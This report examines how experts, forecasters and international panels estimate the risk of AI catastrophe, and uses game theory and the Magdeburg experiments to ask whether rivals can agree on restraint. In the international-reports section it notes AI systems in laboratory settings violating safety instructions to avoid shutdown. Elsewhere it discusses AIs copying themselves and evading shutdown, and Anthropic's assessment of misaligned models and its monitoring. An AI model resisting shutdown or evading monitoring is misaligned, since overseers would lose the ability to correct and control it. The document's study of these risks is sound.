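| Future AI advances cause the disaster | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The event in the last row is one way for the event in the first row to happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. Much smaller groups gave the same medians, 5 and 10 per cent, in 2022.

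Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps most researchers think any disaster would come this century. They may also have paid little attention to the date.

The mean is about three times the median in the first row because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent, their median would be 5 and their mean 16.4, almost exactly the figures in the survey. The two highest answers would account for nearly three-quarters of that mean. An official who wanted to play down the danger could truthfully report that the typical researcher thinks it unlikely, while another could truthfully report that researchers on average put the chance at about one in six.

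Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an evening event about AI risk at Harvard University, which used almost the same wording as the survey in the first row. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent and its median answer was in the 40–60 per cent band. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. The organisers also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

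Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for its links to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, so worried people could be over-represented. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it. She ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results had not appeared by October 2025, so the table shows what researchers thought before most of the recent progress.

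### Forecasters and a newer panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The 169 participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other over several months. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 and 2.1 per cent. Most of the gap between the two groups remained after the months of discussion.

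The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026 with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. Instead of asking for a single number, the institute asked what the chance would be under different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

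| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, though both come from the same panel in the same month. In the slow scenario, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the estimate by 25. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which fits the last two columns, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

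To turn this table into one forecast, we would need the probability of each scenario, which the panel's earlier results don't quite provide. The institute's 2025 figure of 23 per cent for rapid progress is the average expert's prediction of what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone could be certain of moderate progress and still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid. If the figure were the probability of rapid progress, and progress were otherwise slow, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2, or 3.8 per cent (ignoring a moderate scenario in between). The institute first reported the figure as that probability, but corrected the wording after objections from readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that launched the panel.

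Experts and superforecasters are much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public gave 35 per cent. So superforecasters don't generally think AI is safer than experts do. Some forecasters wrote that they expected a smaller disaster to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

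The probability of AI catastrophe is an awkward measure of danger because, unlike a count of Soviet missile launchers, it depends on what governments are expected to do about the danger. If forecasters expect governments to restrain AI, they give a lower number, and a government that reads the lower number may see less need for restraint.

According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5 per cent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, as of March 2026, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was one in six, with AI responsible for about ten percentage points. Both AI figures are within the 2026 panel's range of 0.08 to 10 per cent, but that range includes almost any estimate that isn't extreme.

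### Why argument did not bring agreement

Estimates may vary so widely because some experts haven't thought about the question. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried probably read more about the danger, so familiarity could be a result of worry as well as a cause.

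A better test is to have informed people who disagree discuss the question with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2023 with 22 people, some concerned about AI and others sceptical of the danger. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They spent about eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments and revising their forecasts of an existential AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from about 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

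The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between their estimates, or one percentage point out of twenty.

Bayes' theorem shows why a single piece of evidence does so little. It multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 per cent is odds of about 1 to 832. Suppose both groups see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10:

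- concerned: 10 to 4, or 71 per cent
- sceptics: 10 to 832, or 1.2 per cent

Both groups have responded correctly and in the same direction, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Raising a sceptic's estimate to 20 per cent would take a likelihood ratio of about 208. Hardly any evidence short of a near-disaster could be that strong, especially since the groups would probably also disagree about the ratio.

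Their disagreement was partly about timing. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Severe harm included a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The sceptics expected change to be slower and people to adapt. The groups also disagreed about where the burden of proof should lie, which an experiment can't easily settle. The sceptics thought that a claim as unusual as human extinction needed strong evidence, whereas the concerned group thought that building something more intelligent than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

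This result limits what Field's finding can explain. Ignorance may account for much of the spread among AI researchers in general, but the sceptics in this study barely changed their estimates after weeks spent with the best arguments for worry.

### What 5 per cent means here

An expert's estimate of the probability of human extinction is a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which the expert would bet if the bet could be paid out. Nobody can check it against repeated outcomes, as they can with a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on many days, anyone can count whether it rained on about 30 per cent of them.

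Degrees of belief aren't arbitrary. They have to be consistent, which the AI Impacts answers were not, and people can build up a record on questions that resolve sooner. But skill at predicting next year's elections may be little evidence of good judgement about an event that has never happened. Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because they gave that outcome a probability of 99.88 per cent and the concerned group gave it 80 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 1.25.

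Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. In an experiment reported with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave answers of a few per cent when asked for a percentage. When the researchers asked for odds of "1 in X" and showed examples of rare events, the median fell below one in a million.

Two governments that agreed to average the two estimates would still have to choose a method. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent. Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives 1.7 per cent. Neither method is neutral, and the ordinary average depends mostly on the worried side's estimate.

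### Beijing and Washington

All of these exercises are run from the West, and there seems to be no Chinese counterpart with published probabilities. AI Impacts does survey some researchers who studied in Asia. In 2016 they expected AI to outperform humans at every task within about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. This difference is about timing, but it is a reason not to assume that Chinese experts would assess the danger as Western experts do.

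Statements by Chinese scientists and officials about the dangers of AI are often close to those of Western scientists. In March 2024 senior Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in Beijing, and together they signed a statement proposing red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In January 2025 the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that one can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. A Chinese standards committee included loss of human control in its 2024 AI safety framework and expanded its coverage of the subject in 2025.

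These statements show that some influential people in China take the danger seriously, but not how likely they think it is or how far it shapes policy. Scientists who attend such meetings are a self-selected group, like the Harvard audience. Official Chinese documents also discuss at length dangers that worry Washington much less, such as content that threatens political security or social stability.

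In its July 2025 AI strategy, "Winning the Race", the Trump administration directed officials to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. In June 2026 the American government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most capable models. That fits a fear about who gets the technology better than a fear that nobody will be able to control it.

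American officials do care about catastrophe, though. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61 per cent of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level at which they would push for action. This question avoids some of the problems with numerical estimates. The 61 per cent would include someone who estimates 1 per cent and would act at 0.5 per cent, as well as someone who estimates 20 per cent and would act at 10 per cent. Two governments might likewise agree that the danger is high enough to act on while disagreeing about its size. They would still have to mean the same danger, and Beijing's and Washington's concerns appear to overlap most clearly on misuse by terrorists and criminals.

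### The two international reports

Governments have set up two bodies to give them a common assessment. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. China backed the 2026 report, but the United States, which had backed the first one, declined to.

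The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve until February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the panel includes two Americans despite the US vote, along with two Chinese members.

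The 2026 reports reach similar conclusions. According to the safety report, AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and methods of managing them are getting better but remain insufficient. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, finds that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them and that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, which is part of what the 2023 study's participants had wanted to know.

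The two reports' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, because Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. The safety report makes no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes, and the UN panel has a similar rule. Neither report's summary gives a probability of catastrophe. The UN panel writes only that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a statement that LeCun and Yampolskiy could probably both accept.

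The panel is much more definite about the computing power and AI capabilities that already exist. It reports that 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15 per cent in China, and it reproduces American measures such as METR's time horizons. Scientists from both countries have therefore put their names to the same figures, although their governments have not.

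According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act on "this shared evidence", and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the report put AI's uneven effects into "a shared scientific language". In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) highlighted that the members came from all five UN regional groups. But the panel describes its text as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point, and it doesn't list who disagrees with what. The American intelligence estimates of 1960 were more useful in this respect because they recorded each agency's dissent.

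### Low risk, for different reasons

Two assessors may agree on how large a danger is but disagree about why. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, pose a low risk of catastrophic harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the 186-page report, describes misalignment as the most formalised of the report's three threat models. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment.

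In October METR, the group that measures time horizons, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

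This matters because capabilities change quickly. Two hypothetical assessors might each estimate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the chance that a model is capable of causing one by the chance that it is misaligned and the chance that safeguards fail.

| Assessor | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once a model is certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the training | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
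| Trusts the limits on ability | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

Today the two give the same estimate. When a stronger model arrives, their estimates differ by a factor of 20, although neither has changed its mind about training or safeguards. Two governments that had signed a statement calling the risk low could diverge in the same way within a year. A shared threat assessment therefore has to include where the danger comes from.

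Access also affected the reviewers' conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. A Chinese official would have only the public version, and might well discount a favourable review that the company could block.

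In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the catastrophic risk was low, but found the report's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic gave METR more access for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, including extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

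The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it's hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. She also notes that after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The two competitors became worried enough to hold back a little without an agreed probability of disaster. However, they are companies in the same country, and each could follow the other's incidents in the news.

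## Whether restraint requires an agreed measure: theory and experiments

The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic are a small piece of evidence against premise 3, which holds that rivals must agree on a danger before their fear can become restraint. Game theory allows a more general test, because we can change what two rivals know and keep everything else the same. It supports the premise only in part. Rivals can show restraint even if they disagree a good deal about how bad a disaster would be, but their restraint depends heavily on whether they know where the disaster begins.

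### What an agreed number does for bargainers

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to coordinate without speaking to each other. In one question, two people could share $100 if each wrote down a claim and the claims totaled no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, two commanders each had to choose a line on a map and would clash unless their lines matched. Of 45 people, 28 chose the river. Schelling (1980), in *Strategy of Conflict*, calls such outcomes focal points, which stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them.

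Focal points also help bargainers who can talk to each other. Each would usually concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and knows that the other would too, so neither has an obvious reason to stop at any particular figure. A conspicuous figure gives them a reason, which Schelling puts as "If not here, where?" Countries that had argued over complicated formulas for funding a post-war relief agency settled on a flat 1 per cent of national product.

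A focal point doesn't have to be fair or accurate. In another of Schelling's questions, someone finds $16 and argues with the owner about the reward, until a mediator suggests $5. All 15 people who answered accepted that figure. A limit of 2,400 launchers or 10^25 operations could end a negotiation in the same way, even if launchers or operations were a poor measure of the danger.

Extra numbers can make each one less useful as a basis for agreement. Schelling asked pairs of people, with incomes given as $100 and $150, to divide a $25 tax, and most split it in proportion to income. When the question also mentioned family size and spending habits, most chose equal shares. Governments negotiating over AI would have benchmarks, time horizons, chips and training compute to choose from, and each could argue for the measure that suited it.

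An agreed measure may also prevent fights that start from a misjudgement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war for the whole sum, but war costs each state $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects war to be worth $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

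Fearon points out that ignorance can't fully explain war, since both states would gain by telling each other what they know. But each also has reasons to bluff or to hide its strength. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even. Japan had better information, but the Russians had no reason to believe what it said about the quality of its army. Satellite counts of missile silos avoided this problem because neither superpower had to take the other's word.

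*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that rivals may act on rumours that one of them is months from an AI breakthrough. A trusted count of chips could disprove a rumour about a secret data centre, but not one about a better algorithm.

Even states that agree on their relative strength can fight. A state may demand too much because it doesn't know how much its rival is willing to suffer. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, since a more generous offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the state that makes it. A state may also attack because it expects its rival to become stronger and then break any bargain they make today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers this commitment problem the greater danger in the approach to superintelligence. A better measure of AI progress wouldn't solve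 the commitment problem, and might make it worse by showing the weaker state how fast it was falling behind.

An agreed count also lets each side see a breach. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes two players who meet twice. At the first meeting, each gets 3 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, but a player who is aggressive towards a friendly one gets 5. At the second, each gets 5 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive. If each promises to stay friendly only as long as the other does, a player who cheats at the first meeting gains 2 there but loses 3 at the second.

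The threat works only if the victim notices the cheating. If the victim notices with probability *d*, the cheater's expected loss is 3*d*, so a player gains by cheating unless *d* is above two-thirds. *The Tragedy of Productivity* similarly notes that the classic results on repeated cooperation assume that players can observe each other's actions perfectly.

### A game with a known and an unknown threshold

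Suppose two states can prevent a disaster through restraint, which we can count in units. Each unit lowers the payoff of the state that contributes it by 1. If their total restraint falls short of a threshold, the disaster occurs and lowers each state's payoff by 80.

If both states know that the threshold is 50 and each contributes 25, neither wants to change. A state that contributed 24 would save 1 and lose 80, and a state that contributed 26 would give up 1 more and gain nothing. Other ways of dividing the 50 are stable too, even 50 and 0, because a state would rather contribute 50 than lose 80, but the equal split is a focal point.

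Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal chance, an example of what researchers call threshold uncertainty. The average is still 50, but no single unit is decisive any longer. Each unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.8 to the state that contributes it and 1.6 to the pair. A state would give up 1 to gain 0.8, so neither state contributes anything. Disaster is then certain, and each loses 80. If each had contributed 50, both would have been safe and each would have been 30 better off.

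Uncertainty about the loss does much less harm. If both states know that the threshold is 50, but the loss could be anything from 40 to 120, the average loss is still 80, and a risk-neutral state (one that cares only about the average) behaves as it did before. It would contribute its 25 even if it were certain to lose only 40. So even if one state expected a loss three times as large as the other did, both would still contribute.

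If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width *w*, each unit of restraint within the range is worth 80/*w* to the party that exercises it. Restraint can therefore persist if the range is no wider than 80.

| Where the threshold is | Value of a unit to its maker | Value to the pair | Total restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50 | 80 for the last unit needed | 160 | 50 |
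| Between 30 and 70 | 2 | 4 | 70 |
| Between 0 and 100 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

Moderate uncertainty produces more restraint than certainty, because both states hold back enough to be safe in the worst case. But once the range of uncertainty is wider than 80, restraint falls to zero.

This result depends on the size of the disaster, which matters for AI because some people fear human extinction. If each state would lose 200 in the disaster, each unit contributed would be worth 2 to the state contributing it, even if the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and contributions of 50 each would be stable. However, a state also has to consider whether the danger is real. If it thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that it was, it would treat a loss of 200 as a loss of 60, contribute nothing and leave a more worried rival to contribute alone. If the threshold were known to be 50, the same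 expected loss of 60 would easily justify contributing a share of 25.

So to do its equal share, each state needs to expect a loss of only 25 when the threshold is known, but 100 when it could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Disagreement about the size of the danger is therefore much more damaging when the threshold is unknown.

### The Magdeburg experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested a version of this game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1.00 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but every member lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, knowing that neither was binding. The instructions didn't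 mention the climate.

When the threshold was 150 chips, the obvious solution was for each student to buy 15. That left everyone with €12.50 from the game, while each student in a group that bought nothing would lose €4. In the uncertain versions, a computerised spinning wheel determined the threshold, the loss or both after the students had bought their chips. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Mean chips bought by a group |
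|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was unknown, students proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but bought about half that number. Only four of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of success, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

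Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. They reused two of their earlier versions and ran three new ones with another 300 students. In theory, cooperation should fail when the range is wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, or 15/(1 − 0.05), which is 15.8 chips. (The limit of 80 in the two-state game comes from the same formula.)

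| Threshold | Width | Mean chips bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The drop occurs between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. Results for the 145–155 range are weaker than the theory suggests, since six of the ten groups left themselves a 20 to 70 per cent chance of disaster. The difference from the version with a known threshold was not statistically significant, but comparing ten groups with ten others could easily miss a real difference.

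These results also show that a focal point, an obvious total to settle on, did not hold once each student could gain by buying fewer chips. Students facing the 140–160 range had an excellent focal point, because 16 chips each makes exactly 160, and 69 per cent of them proposed that total. Students facing the 145–155 range would have needed 15.5 chips each to reach 155, and they could not buy half a chip. Yet none of the 140–160 groups reached even 140.

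A range of 140 to 160 is only about 7 per cent either side of the middle, and nobody can locate a dangerous level of AI nearly that precisely. Proposed and enacted thresholds for training compute differ by a factor of 100. But the 7 per cent figure should not be applied to AI, because the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can withstand depends on the stakes. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would have made cooperation stable even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large.

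According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than people facing none. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that the earlier experiments told players the odds, which governments wouldn't know for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups did worse without the odds, others that found no significant effect, and one in which uncertainty increased cooperation between two groups. Two groups resemble the United States and China more closely than ten individuals do, but this is a single result.

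### Students and governments

The students in Magdeburg played anonymously and only once for real money, so nobody could punish a free rider later. Governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate, which should make cooperation easier for them than for the students. There are also only two leading AI powers, so each would bear a larger share of the damage from any disaster and would find it harder to free-ride unnoticed.

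Other differences make the governments' problem harder. The students were equals, and none of them gained when the others lost. A government that abandons restraint in AI may gain a military or commercial lead over its rival, which could be worth far more than what it saves. The students also knew the rules and the possible losses, whereas governments disagree about whether the AI danger exists. Officials must also answer to voters, companies and armed forces that may see the danger differently.

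The experiments are therefore good evidence that uncertainty about the threshold can destroy cooperation among people who want to cooperate and can talk to each other, but weak evidence about how much uncertainty two governments could tolerate.

### Races in which knowledge is dangerous

Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

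The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by *Δ*, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the other team could overtake it by cutting safety and would gain from doing so despite the added risk. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

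Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, more knowledge always means more danger. In the second, the teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. A weak team that can't see its rival takes risks in the hope that the rival is weak too. If it could see that it was far behind, it would have little reason to try. (Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.)

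In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*mk*))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 1, a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time, and at *m* = 6 it wins 95 per cent of the time. In their main example, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In a highly decisive race, two states that discover they are close will sacrifice a lot of safety for a tiny advantage. When luck matters more, this does less harm, and public knowledge has the benefit of calming states that are far apart.

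Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. During the missile gap, Americans wrongly believed they were far behind and built quickly. After Sputnik, they learned from a public demonstration that they were close behind in space, and they sped up again. These examples are suggestive but aren't much of a test, because there is only one for each combination of knowledge and gap, and the main danger in the missile race was war rather than the accident during development that the model describes.

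Nobody knows how decisive winning an AI race would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even very rapid AI progress might not give the leader a decisive advantage over its rivals, partly because they could steal its models. That would make winning less valuable and reduce the temptation to cut corners. The race models also assume that everyone knows how much each choice improves safety, but Rendall and colleagues expect even developers who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe.

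A more important limitation is that the teams in these two models can't make agreements. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the size of the gap between the two states determines whether they can avoid a race. They would presumably need a fair idea of the gap to strike this bargain, so information about the gap may be necessary for an agreement, even though it is dangerous without one.

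### Caution under uncertainty

Uncertainty can also be a reason to hold back. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, argue that if each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last, greater uncertainty means greater expected damage. For example, if damage equals the square of the warming, a certain three degrees causes 9 units of damage, while an even chance of one degree or five causes 13 on average, although the average warming is the same. On this reasoning, governments that know little about advanced AI should be more careful with it.

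This is a good argument about what the world as a whole should do, but it doesn't show that each state will do it. In the two-state game, the states should together contribute 100 units when the threshold is between 0 and 100, but they contribute none. Most of the Magdeburg students were risk-averse according to their questionnaires, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that this made no discernible difference to how the students played.

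Caution is a more reliable motive for restraint when holding back mainly protects the state that does it. Bundy thought that uncertainty deterred both superpowers, and each had good reason to expect that starting a nuclear war would destroy its own cities. A developer that fears losing control of its next model is in a similar position, which may help explain the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic. Caution is less reliable when a developer thinks the danger will come from the combined progress of many companies, or several years from now.

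### What rivals have to be able to see

If rivals rely only on fear of a disaster, they need to know fairly precisely where it begins. They don't need to agree on how bad it would be, as long as each expects to lose more from it than from its share of the restraint. If they know the threshold, they may not even need to count each other's stock, because each can see that the other would hurt itself by cheating. Under those conditions, 98 per cent of students in Magdeburg kept their pledges without any means of enforcement.

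For AI, nobody knows where that threshold is, and researchers may not find it before somebody crosses it. Rivals could instead choose a limit and penalise anyone who breaks it. In the game where the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100, suppose the two states agree to contribute 50 each. A state that contributes one unit less saves 1 but suffers 0.8 in added risk, so a penalty of slightly more than 0.2 per missing unit is enough to make the agreement stable. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a similar approach to the climate, with penalties such as trade restrictions. But a state can't penalise a shortfall it can't see, so under this kind of agreement the rivals need to count each other's stock, or at least the part the agreement limits.

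The best limit may therefore be one that inspectors can check easily, even if it tracks the danger poorly. Finke considers the related question of when a treaty should relax its limits on AI, and notes that conditions that capture the risk more accurately are generally harder to verify. Finke would give accuracy more weight. That makes sense for deciding when to lift a limit, since a mistake could be disastrous. But the game suggests giving verification more weight for keeping a limit in place, provided the limit is strict enough to be safe.

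Premise 3 is too strong. In theory, restraint requires either a known threshold or a countable limit with penalties, and in both cases each side must think the danger is large enough to justify restraint. A government as sceptical as the forecasters who put the risk of an existential AI catastrophe at 0.12 per cent might not think so, however good the count was. The race models also suggest that if two closely matched rivals reveal their capabilities before they agree on a limit, they may cut safety to get ahead.

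## Restraint with and without agreed counts: five cases

The historical record only partly fits premise 3, which holds that rivals must agree on a danger before their fear can lead to restraint. If the premise were right, treaties should have followed agreed measures and failed without them. But the superpowers signed two bans without counting anything, and half a century later the United States and Russia let a treaty with excellent counts lapse.

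### The test ban of 1963

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. It sets no numerical limits and provides for no inspectors.

The governments could all measure fallout. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, which collects in bones, and by the late 1950s laboratories in many countries were finding it in milk and children's teeth. A United Nations committee with American and Soviet members published measurements in 1958 and 1962.

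Scientists still disagreed widely about the harm from fallout. Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the American hydrogen bomb, compared the risk to that of being an ounce overweight. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet one, calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded would eventually kill thousands of people. These claims are closer than they sound. If fallout gave everyone an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, no individual would have much reason to worry, but 30,000 of the 3 billion people then alive would die. Observation could not settle the harder question of whether such tiny doses did any harm at all, because nobody could detect 30,000 extra deaths among hundreds of millions of ordinary cancer deaths.

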